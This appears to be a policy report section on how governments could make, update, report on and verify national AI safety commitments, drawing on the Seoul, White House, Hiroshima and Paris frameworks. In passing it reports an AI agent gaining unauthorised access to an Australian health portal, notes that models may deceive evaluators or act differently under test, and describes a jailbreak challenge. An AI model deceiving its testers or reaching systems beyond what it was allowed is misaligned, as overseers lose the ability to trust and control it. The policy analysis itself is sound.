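Even at the slowest rate in the table, task length would grow 380-fold in five years, so the case against a five-year cycle doesn't depend on knowing the rate. The larger numbers are not forecasts. A millionfold increase would turn a one-hour task into about 500 years of work, which nobody could test. Progress may slow, and evaluators already struggle to measure the best models, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model also doesn't become more dangerous in exact proportion to the length of its tasks.

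With a yearly cycle, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would grow between three and 16 times from one deadline to the next. Yearly reports would also be a lot of work. Some states will miss two deadlines in a row for their climate reports, which are due only every two years. An overworked ministry could easily resubmit last year's text with a new date.

### Fixed dates and triggering events

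The main advantage of a fixed date is that anyone can see when a government has missed it. Its weakness is that important developments can happen the day after. Governments could instead promise to update their commitments after relevant events, such as the release of a new model, a model crossing a capability threshold or a serious incident.

Releases are the easiest of these events to observe, because companies advertise them. But a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and companies release so many versions that a government with several frontier developers would constantly be revising its commitment. It would make more sense to require an update only if the new model changes one of the government's answers, for example because it falls just below the threshold but is as capable as the models above it.

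A capability threshold is a better guide than a fixed date to when the rules need changing. Suppose states agree to revisit their commitments when any model's time horizon reaches 24 hours, and the best model's is now six hours. Two doublings would take eight months if the time horizon doubles every four months, or 14 months if it doubles every seven. Officials could prepare for the update without knowing its date. However, a government that does not want to revisit its commitment could choose a scoring rule that keeps every model below the threshold.

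The supporters of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models proposed an institution with this kind of trigger, one that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Unless it could declare on its own that a threshold had been crossed, the institution would depend on the state whose company built the model. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has also talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. States could let such a board declare when a threshold has been crossed, though the state with the model would probably resist.

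Serious incidents are hard to ignore once they become public, but an update made after an incident is too late to prevent it. Governments may also disagree about which incidents count as serious, since the European and Californian definitions already differ.

States could combine the two approaches. Each government would file a report on a fixed date every year, even if only to confirm that nothing had changed, and an update within, say, 30 days of certain events. The yearly report would have to list all such events since the previous report. A government that had skipped an update would have to admit it or make a false statement, which is riskier than silence because a leak or a company's announcement could expose it.

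### Filing together or in turn

If all governments file on the same day, readers can compare commitments written with the same knowledge of the technology, and no government can wait to see how little the others promise. If governments file in turn, later ones can learn from earlier ones, and reviewers can spread out their work, but the technology will change between filings. If 12 states filed one a month, then at the four-month doubling rate, models could do tasks nearly seven times as long when the last state filed as when the first did.

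States could get most of both benefits by separating the date a report describes from the date it is reviewed. Every government might describe its rules and tests as they stood on 1 January, and reviewers could then review three or four countries a month. But a common deadline helps only if governments meet it, and only about a dozen met the last one for climate pledges.

### Weakening or ending a commitment

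A government can usually rewrite a commitment it wrote itself, and companies have shown that self-chosen limits are easy to weaken. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports on a review of AI companies for the Future of Life Institute. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts", having weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

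Common reporting rules could not forbid such changes without dictating the content of the commitments, but they could slow the changes and make them visible. The Seoul commitments contain a mild reporting rule. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company that changes its approach must say so publicly and explain why. It doesn't have to announce the change in advance, so others may learn of a weaker policy only once it applies.

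The most detailed work on ending AI commitments concerns a negotiated limit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, and asks what conditions should allow them to raise the cap. Finke rates several conditions on four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the condition is met only when the risk has fallen, followed by leaving states enough sovereignty, being verifiable and having a successful precedent.

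| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

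The most accurate condition is the hardest to write down. A treaty might require a model that resists all attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total without anyone succeeding on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Counting incidents is simpler, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause a few, and a period without incidents among limited models is weak evidence that stronger ones are safe.

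Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke looked at a group of treaties, including the main nuclear arms treaties and the Paris climate agreement, and found none that states what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. Most only set rules for how a state may leave. Several arms treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the party itself decides whether they have. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002. North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise its withdrawal.

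Finke therefore recommends deferring the problem. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest frontier data centre construction so far, which took about four months. If an outsider began building one, the parties would have time to respond before it was ready.

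Five years is a long time to wait for the conditions, although a cap on compute would presumably slow progress in the meantime. A party that wanted the cap to end might also be able to end it just by refusing every proposal, including the extension. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of parties could be enough, but the other states might not accept this.

For commitments that governments write themselves, the notice period is probably the most useful part of the proposal. Finke notes that four months is fairly short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of 86 that other researchers examined. The Paris climate agreement requires a year. If task length doubles every four months, it would double once during Finke's notice period and three times during a year's notice. A government that feared a rival would be unlikely to accept a year's notice for a limit on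 development, though it might for a duty to report incidents.

Readers can often tell when a government has weakened its commitment, even if they cannot rank it against another state's, because the old and new versions use the same terms. Raising a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP or extending a reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days weakens the commitment. A revision that weakens one term and strengthens another is harder to judge, such as one that raises the threshold but adds an independent tester. A commitment can also weaken without any change to its text if officials adopt a test that is easier for models to cheat on. The duty to give notice should therefore cover test methods as well as wording.

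### What the public sees and what only governments see

Some information about AI safety should stay secret. A detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone else do the same, and a full description of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them. But governments and companies can use the same reasons to hide failures.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies must be open about how they carry out their promises unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. They should share what they withhold with trusted parties, including the government of the country where they are based. The American government might then have the details about OpenAI, and the South Korean government the details about Naver. Neither government could fully compare the two companies' safety work unless they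 exchanged these details, and a third country could compare only what both companies had published.

Allies do make such exchanges. In a statement reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, Britain and Canada promise to share more information on AI security, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Arrangements like this let friendly governments compare their work in more detail, but they are least likely to include the rivals whose restraint matters most, such as China, which would not be given Five Eyes reports.

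A government that withholds dangerous details could still say that it is doing so. It might publish a summary of how many models it tested, who tested them and when, which kinds of risk the tests covered, and whether any result led a developer to delay or change a release. It could share the dangerous details only with other governments or keep them to itself. The summary would let outsiders distinguish a government that tests in secret from one that does not test at all, although they could not judge the quality of the tests from it.

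### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The nearest working example of common reporting for AI is the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which the OECD runs for the G7. Companies and other organisations fill it in, but states do not report on themselves. Their answers can help show whether readers can compare responses to shared questions, but not how candid a government would be about its own conduct.

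The G7 began the process at its Hiroshima summit in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations answer 39 questions in seven sections, which cover:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- public reporting on what systems can and cannot do
- internal governance and incident handling
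- labelling AI-generated content
- research on safety
- benefits to society

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first reporting cycle for the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. The OECD published 19 reports in May 2025, and the total reached 24 by late November. (A later OECD page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives 25 for the first round.) Japanese organisations filed nine of the 24, American ones seven, Canadian and German ones two each, and organisations from four other countries one each. Eighteen reports came from large organisations and three from organisations with fewer than ten employees. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had filed a report.

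Participation was open to organisations in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This appears to exclude Chinese companies.

The framework set no page limit and left most questions open-ended. According to Bogen and colleagues, this flexibility let very different organisations take part but made their reports hard to compare. Reports ran from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described policies for the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mostly about specific models. Some answered as developers and others as users of somebody else's model. A reader comparing how two companies test their models might find a company-wide principle in one report and a description of one product in the other.

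Many questions were also worded as "Does your organization do X?", so companies could answer yes without saying what they did. Most companies did not clearly separate measures already in use from those they were planning or trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates. Some large developers, which had the staff to answer fully, relied heavily on documents they had already published. When an answer was just a link to a web page, the company could later change its answer by editing the page.

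Bogen and colleagues think some companies would resist stronger comparison if it exposed gaps in their practices. They cite interviews by University of Tokyo researchers in which participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Governments would have the same motive, and probably more power to keep the questions vague.

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an article on the first 19 reports, lists changes that participants wanted, including structured answer options, modules for different roles and yearly updates to the questions. Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, adopts at least some of these changes. According to OECD (2026), it has a simpler structure and separate questions for model developers, companies that build applications and companies that deploy them. It also covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it. The published list includes OpenAI,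 Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and a preparatory school, but not Google, Anthropic or Meta.

Separate questions for each role should help readers compare one model developer with another, which is the comparison that matters for frontier safety, but they will not help much if the answers remain vague. Bogen and colleagues also recommended numerical measures, a minimum set of expected details, and information on whether anyone independent had audited parts of a report. The OECD's summary of the changes mentions none of these. The OECD's next analysis will use reports filed by 1 September 2026 and should give a better idea of how much version 2.0 has improved comparability.

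A questionnaire for governments could avoid the worst of these problems by asking how many frontier models companies released last year, how many of those the country's AI safety institute tested beforehand, how many days it had for each, and which parts of the process exist only as plans. These questions would be better than "Does your AI safety institute test frontier models before release?", which encourages governments to answer yes.

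### What companies delivered after Seoul

The Seoul commitments set a deadline, so they are a fair test of whether deadlines work for voluntary promises. Sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish a framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, which began in France on 10 February 2025. More companies joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added names to the list on 7 February, three days before the deadline.

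An early version of METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from after the deadline, lists published frameworks for 11 of the 20 signatories. Of the other nine, seven had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Ten of the 11 frameworks came from the original 16 signatories, and xAI's was still a draft.

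The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used a stricter test. It checked whether each of the 16 original signatories had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and concluded that ten had not. Those ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the best grade, a B-minus.

Progress after the deadline was slow. Of the 12 companies with a published policy by December 2025, only NVIDIA had been missing from the earlier list, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The deadline may have prompted some companies to publish sooner, since several frameworks appeared shortly before it. It had little effect on the companies that missed it, probably because they faced no consequences.

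The content of the frameworks is also thin. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them and found that a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would reach 54 percent. That is triple the median, which implies a median of about 18 percent. The commitments were so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted a persistent gap between what companies publish and what they do. They thought Chinese companies had stronger basic accountability on some points, because China has binding rules on labelling content and reporting incidents.

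A deadline for publishing a document is easy to enforce, at least through public embarrassment, because anyone can see whether the document has been published. But a company can meet the deadline with a document that commits it to very little, and a government could do the same.

### How companies scored on their White House commitments

Eight earlier voluntary commitments, which the Biden administration obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023, had no deadline and no reporting duty. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered testing models for dangers, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI for social benefit.

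*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far companies had kept their commitments. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator that these documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

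The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple came last with 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages, 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only the lower one fits its other figures, because none of the remaining five companies earned more than two of the three available points and the average therefore cannot be above 20.8 percent. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, at 34.4 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and no company earned the one for helping citizens understand the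 technology.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence in the company's publications. It does not prove that the company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Low scores on security are especially ambiguous, because a company may protect its model weights well without publishing how. Wang and colleagues reply that for each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

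High scores can also mislead. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies received the points automatically because they did not make models that produce either. Among the eight that did, the average was 84 percent. A common format for governments would need a "not applicable" entry, so that a country without frontier developers did not appear to have a perfect record of testing them.

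The two scorers agreed on 75.6 percent of their initial decisions. That is reasonable for such vague commitments, but they still disagreed 117 times, even though they were colleagues reading public documents with the same goal. Officials from two competing states would probably disagree more often.

The scope of the commitments also changed. The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful than any then released, while the September ones covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A September signatory with a weak model could therefore have duties at a level of capability where a July signatory had none, although their promises were otherwise much the same.

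Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor them or tell the public about progress. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion, fit each company's role, and include a public report after a set period, such as six months. In that report, the company should explain what it did differently because of its promise. The researchers could not determine this in their own study, since many companies would have tested their models and advertised their capabilities anyway.

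### What the Paris Declaration on AI promises

The Paris Declaration on AI is the closest that governments have come to promising comparable reports on frontier models. Its signatories promise to release "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format so that readers can compare them (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also agree to create a shared public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results.

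The Dutch text names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Announcements on the day gave different lists, and Canada's included six governments and ten companies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The declaration remains open to new supporters.

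The wording on publication is firmer than much of the rest. For example, the signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and sharing information about them in good time. Developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate", but they commit without that qualification to having ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

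Even the promise to publish lacks most of the details needed to hold signatories to it. It has no date, no description of the standard format and no named operator for the repository. "Our evaluations" could mean tests by governments, by companies or by both, and signatories do not have to carry out a minimum number. Sierra Leone and Bahrain probably have few evaluations of frontier models to publish.

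The vaguest term is "non-sensitive", because the signatories did not define it and each can presumably decide for itself. Suppose two governments each test ten models and find that three could give real help to an attacker. If one government publishes all ten results in general terms and the other withholds the three worrying ones as sensitive, the repository would show three dangerous models in the first country and none in the second. The most worrying findings are usually the most sensitive, so this bias would be hard to avoid unless governments also had to publish how many results they had withheld.

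The declaration mentions the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the signatories say could help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible". If the network's members agreed on a template and a test for sensitivity, the promise would become much more useful. They would also need a deadline. According to Libnanews, the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

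Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he supports the declaration's content but doubts it will work without regulators and people to follow it up. The record of the earlier voluntary commitments is good reason for doubt. But follow-up may not require a regulator, since the signatories could start by examining one another's reports.

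### What peer review by states can establish

States already examine one another's conduct in several fields. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, runs one of the more demanding schemes. Its 40 recommendations include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries study a state's laws and statistics, then visit to interview officials, banks and others. They grade how far the state's laws meet each recommendation and, separately, how well the system works in practice. FATF's members discuss and approve the report before publication.

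The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes a list of countries under increased monitoring, which can include those with serious weaknesses in their controls against money laundering and terrorist financing. Foreign banks tend to treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion. FATF's reviewers can therefore expect governments to take them seriously, but reviewers of AI commitments could not assume this.

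The separate grades would be worth copying. Reviewers could confirm in an afternoon whether a government has a law requiring tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. To judge whether the law works, they would look at how many tests took place before release, whether the institute had enough time and staff, and whether a bad result ever changed a company's plans. They could interview developers and outside researchers as well as officials, and note where their accounts conflicted. They could also check whether the government had filed its reports on time, explained its changes and answered every question.

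The Financial Action Task Force grades all countries against the same 40 recommendations, but under pledge and review each government writes its own commitment, so reviewers could judge only whether it had done what it promised. A state that promised to publish a list of principles, and did, would get a better grade than one that promised to test every frontier model and tested nine out of ten. Reviewers would need to describe each commitment alongside its grade, or ambitious governments would look worse than cautious ones. They could apply a common standard to the reports, since every state would have accepted the same reporting rules.

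Reviewers from other governments may also have reasons to be lenient. A country that expects its own review next year will hesitate to antagonize others, and states that must approve a report can bargain over its wording. Only a few countries have people who know how to evaluate a frontier model, so the same experts might have to review one another repeatedly.

FATF's timetable would be far too slow for AI commitments. Its current round of evaluations is meant to take about six years, or 18 doublings at the four-month rate. A review would have to be much lighter, perhaps a few weeks of questions and interviews each year, with a full visit only when the answers raised doubts.

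The greatest limitation is that reviewers work mostly with what the state and its companies choose to show them. They could establish from an institute's files that it had tested three models, how it had scored them and what it had told the developers. But if a company had built a fourth model and kept it from the institute, there would be no record of it in the files, and the reviewers would probably find nothing wrong.

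## Whether one state can check another's report

A state's report on its AI commitment may claim that the government adopted the rule it promised, that the country's developers obeyed it, and that their models are safe as a result. Another government can usually check the first claim from public documents. It needs evidence from inside private companies to check the second, and nobody yet knows how to check the third with much confidence.

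### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Suppose a government reports that it requires outside testing of every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, that all its developers complied last year, and that the public is therefore safe from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

A foreign official can check the first claim by reading the law, the regulations under it and the budget of the agency in charge. Anyone could expose a government that lied about its published law. The check fails only when the rule is secret, as with the classified American process for identifying "covered frontier models".

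The second claim depends on records that companies hold, such as training logs, test reports and lists of unreleased models. Even people in the same country can rarely see these. In a paper on auditing frontier developers, Brundage et al. (2026) find that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading companies' safety and security claims are accurate. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that the European Union, the United States and China all have rules or initiatives under which developers report on themselves, but that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

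A state that reports that all its developers complied is also claiming that nobody trained a model without declaring it. Reviewers can't prove this by finding properly tested models, however many they find, although a single undeclared model would disprove it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. Suppose a country declares 20 models and reviewers examine five of them, chosen at random. If one of the 20 went untested, the reviewers have a 25 percent chance of finding it, but they have no chance of finding an untested 21st model that nobody declared.

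The third claim is harder still to verify because it concerns what will happen in use. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to make a model help with a cyberattack and never succeed. They can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of such attempts would work. But if criminals made 100,000 attempts, up to about 300 could succeed without contradicting the test. Even this calculation assumes that the criminals' attempts resemble the testers' and that the model behaves the same in both settings.

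That last assumption may be false, since a model may behave differently under test. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), argues that observing a model's behaviour will never be enough, and that regulators also need evidence about the mechanisms inside it. Researchers still understand those mechanisms poorly, so for now the paper's argument is more a reason to distrust the third claim than a way to check it. Under common reporting rules, governments could be asked to omit that claim and report what the testers did and found.

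### What governments know about their own companies

Checking the second claim depends on a company telling its government the truth and the government telling other states. An honest government can still file a false report if its companies have withheld information from it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites the breach, along with the break-in at Hugging Face, as an example of what states might want to notify each other about.

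Suppose the United States had promised to tell other governments about serious AI incidents and had filed a report in August. Unless OpenAI had already informed them, American officials could have written in good faith that they knew of no incident in Australia. Australian officials could not have contradicted them, even though the portal was Australia's own. A reviewer therefore has to ask both whether a government reported the incidents it knew of and how it would have found out about an incident.

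Neither of the two leading AI powers currently has a good way to check the other's reports. Washington and Beijing apparently agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents. Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that frontier developers in both countries do not now supply the information the channel would need. No federal law specifically requires American companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the White House accord doesn't require reports to regulators either. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on which ones to pass on.

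The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it may lack the expertise to use that power. Lee and Hedlin describe oversight divided among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies. Many of the most experienced technical people work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also finds that Beijing has given no evaluator clear authority to assess frontier risks.

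The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Foreigners cannot rely on what companies publish instead. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

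### American and British testing capacity

The United States has most of the leading Western developers but a small civilian testing body. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. They also cite Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers last year and one from Britain. CAISSI's budget is about $250,000 for each of those American models, roughly the price of five of ARC Prize's most expensive runs of GPT-6 Astra.

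These figures somewhat exaggerate the American weakness. Many of the 59 models are probably not frontier models, and American military and intelligence agencies may test models with money from other budgets. The government also has more control than its testing budget suggests. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing regime in which American officials use export controls to decide which models the public may use. However, these officials still need a way to know which releases to block.

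Since Britain produces so few notable models, its institute presumably works mostly on foreign ones. It might therefore be able to report more than the American government could about how some American models performed, although it sees only what developers agree to show it.

A foreign government would also need its own experts to judge any of these reports. Without anyone who could tell a thorough test from a superficial one, it would be trusting the author's reputation. Most states would have to rely on a shared pool of specialists, and Britain has one of the few that already exist.

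### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Researchers have proposed many ways to close these gaps. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues sort these proposals into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They start from the need to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and they caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others. Other research suggests what each approach might look like in practice.

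Under oversight, the goal that nobody should release a dangerous model by accident could become a specific claim, such as that an outside expert examined Model X for three weeks in March and told the developer what they found. The expert would need access to the model, some of the staff and the relevant records. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed going further by embedding evaluators in AI companies. According to The Indian Express, an outside evaluator would have employee-level access during development and could test whether a model had crossed agreed risk thresholds. Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory.

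Oversight is the most mature of the three, because other industries have used it for decades. American regulators, for example, have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher, 2026). Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 mechanisms, including several others that would suit oversight of AI companies. Five or more employees from different divisions could sign a statement that their company had followed the rules, so the company could lie only if all of them took part. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The American financial regulator gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

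The weakness of oversight is that a foreign state has to trust the overseer. Proof-based methods try to reduce this need by producing evidence that anyone can check. For example, the claim to be checked might be that a company released exactly the model its testers examined. The developer could calculate a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short code that identifies them. Changing even one weight would change the code, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. If the testers sign a report containing the code, others can later compare that code with the released model's.

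Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, that properly designed systems can also keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the weights or data. Proof-based methods need little access to secrets, but the developer has to create the records as events happen, and someone has to make sure that they describe the real system. Hashes and digital signatures are routine, but proofs about a whole frontier training run are at a much earlier stage. Proof that a test took place also doesn't show that the test was any good.

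Infrastructure-based methods examine the chips and data centres that AI development needs. They might be used to check that no site in the country carried out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP except the four the government declared. Inspectors would need access to hardware, either directly or through devices that measure a chip's power use and network traffic. This approach is the only one of the three that provides much evidence about undeclared models.

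Some methods for checking another state's report could be ready soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce in about a year to find out where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald think these checks could also help monitor future international agreements. However, the United States would use them to enforce its own export controls, and a rival is unlikely to accept them in that form.

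More ambitious checks will take longer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, which use security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and the people who work with them. Each layer could catch what another missed, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative deliberately made pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years.

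### Which checks presuppose a shared limit

Most of this research concerns treaties that set the same limit for every state. Self-chosen commitments have no common limit, so only some of the checks apply to them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) groups the measures in eight earlier proposals by the problem they are meant to solve. The first problem is to make sure that the chips inspectors already monitor are not used for anything forbidden. The second is to bring every new chip into a monitored facility, which is feasible because very few companies can make advanced chips. The third is to find undeclared chips, since inspectors would otherwise see only the computing power that states choose to show them.

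The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a strict example. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone whose chips exceed the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors could do their job only because every party would have accepted the same two training thresholds and the same authority. Under pledge and review, one state might have no compute threshold at all.

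The mechanisms that do carry over are those that compare what a state said with what it did.

| Check | Suits a self-chosen commitment? | What the state would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors, interviews, whistleblower channels | Yes | Outsiders may question companies' staff |
| Repeating part of a declared training run | Yes, if the state promised to declare such runs | A trusted party may use the code and data |
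| Register of chip locations | Partly, to show that a list of sites is complete | Owners must declare their chips |
| Satellite search for data centres | Yes, if the commitment depends on large-scale computing | Nothing |
| International approval before training | No | A common threshold and authority |
| Caps on chip production or speed, remote shutdown | No | A common limit on development |

Checks also differ in how much cooperation they require. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) distinguishes methods that need little or no access, methods that need the suspected state's approval, and methods that need special rules on hardware. A state that writes its own commitment can choose how much access to offer, but a partner can use satellites regardless of that choice.

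Satellites are useful mainly for finding large sites. In the analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed those below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this result comes from one open study, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that a state hiding a site would be harder to catch.

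If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, ten thousand of them would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second. They would need roughly 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or more than nine months, to reach a commitment's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that wanted to finish sooner would want a larger site, which satellites should find. So for now, satellites can give some support to a government's claim that it has declared every training run above the threshold.

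Satellites will become less helpful for checking reports as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls to a third each year, two years from now a site a tenth of the size could train an equally capable model in less than 11 months. If a government lowered its threshold to keep covering such models, its commitment would be better, but satellites could no longer help confirm it.

Self-chosen commitments also take more work to check. Inspectors under a treaty can learn one set of rules and apply it everywhere, but 12 states with 12 different commitments may need 12 sets of tests and records. Reviewers of self-chosen commitments would mostly be checking domestic enforcement, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's.

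### What inspectors might learn

A state may refuse inspection even if it has kept its promise. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring it needs, which has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance without threatening the state's security. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that would have to reveal where its military bases are to prove that it has not deployed a weapon there. An enemy could then use those locations to attack the bases in a later war.

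According to this argument, if inspectors must see more to convince a rival than a state can show without endangering itself, no arrangement will satisfy both sides, even if both would prefer restraint. Better methods can reduce what inspectors need to see, and a state can show more if the information is less damaging than it feared.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, applies the argument to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. It assumes that both want to avoid surprises, but says that a large enough lead in AI might give a lasting advantage. The larger the expected advantage, the more a state would lose by revealing its plans.

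Almost no state would give a rival access to the weights of its best model, because an inspector who copied them would have the whole model, whereas one who measures a missile learns only some facts about it. But most claims about testing can be checked without that access. A tester can send questions to a model and read its answers, and a hash can show that two copies are the same.

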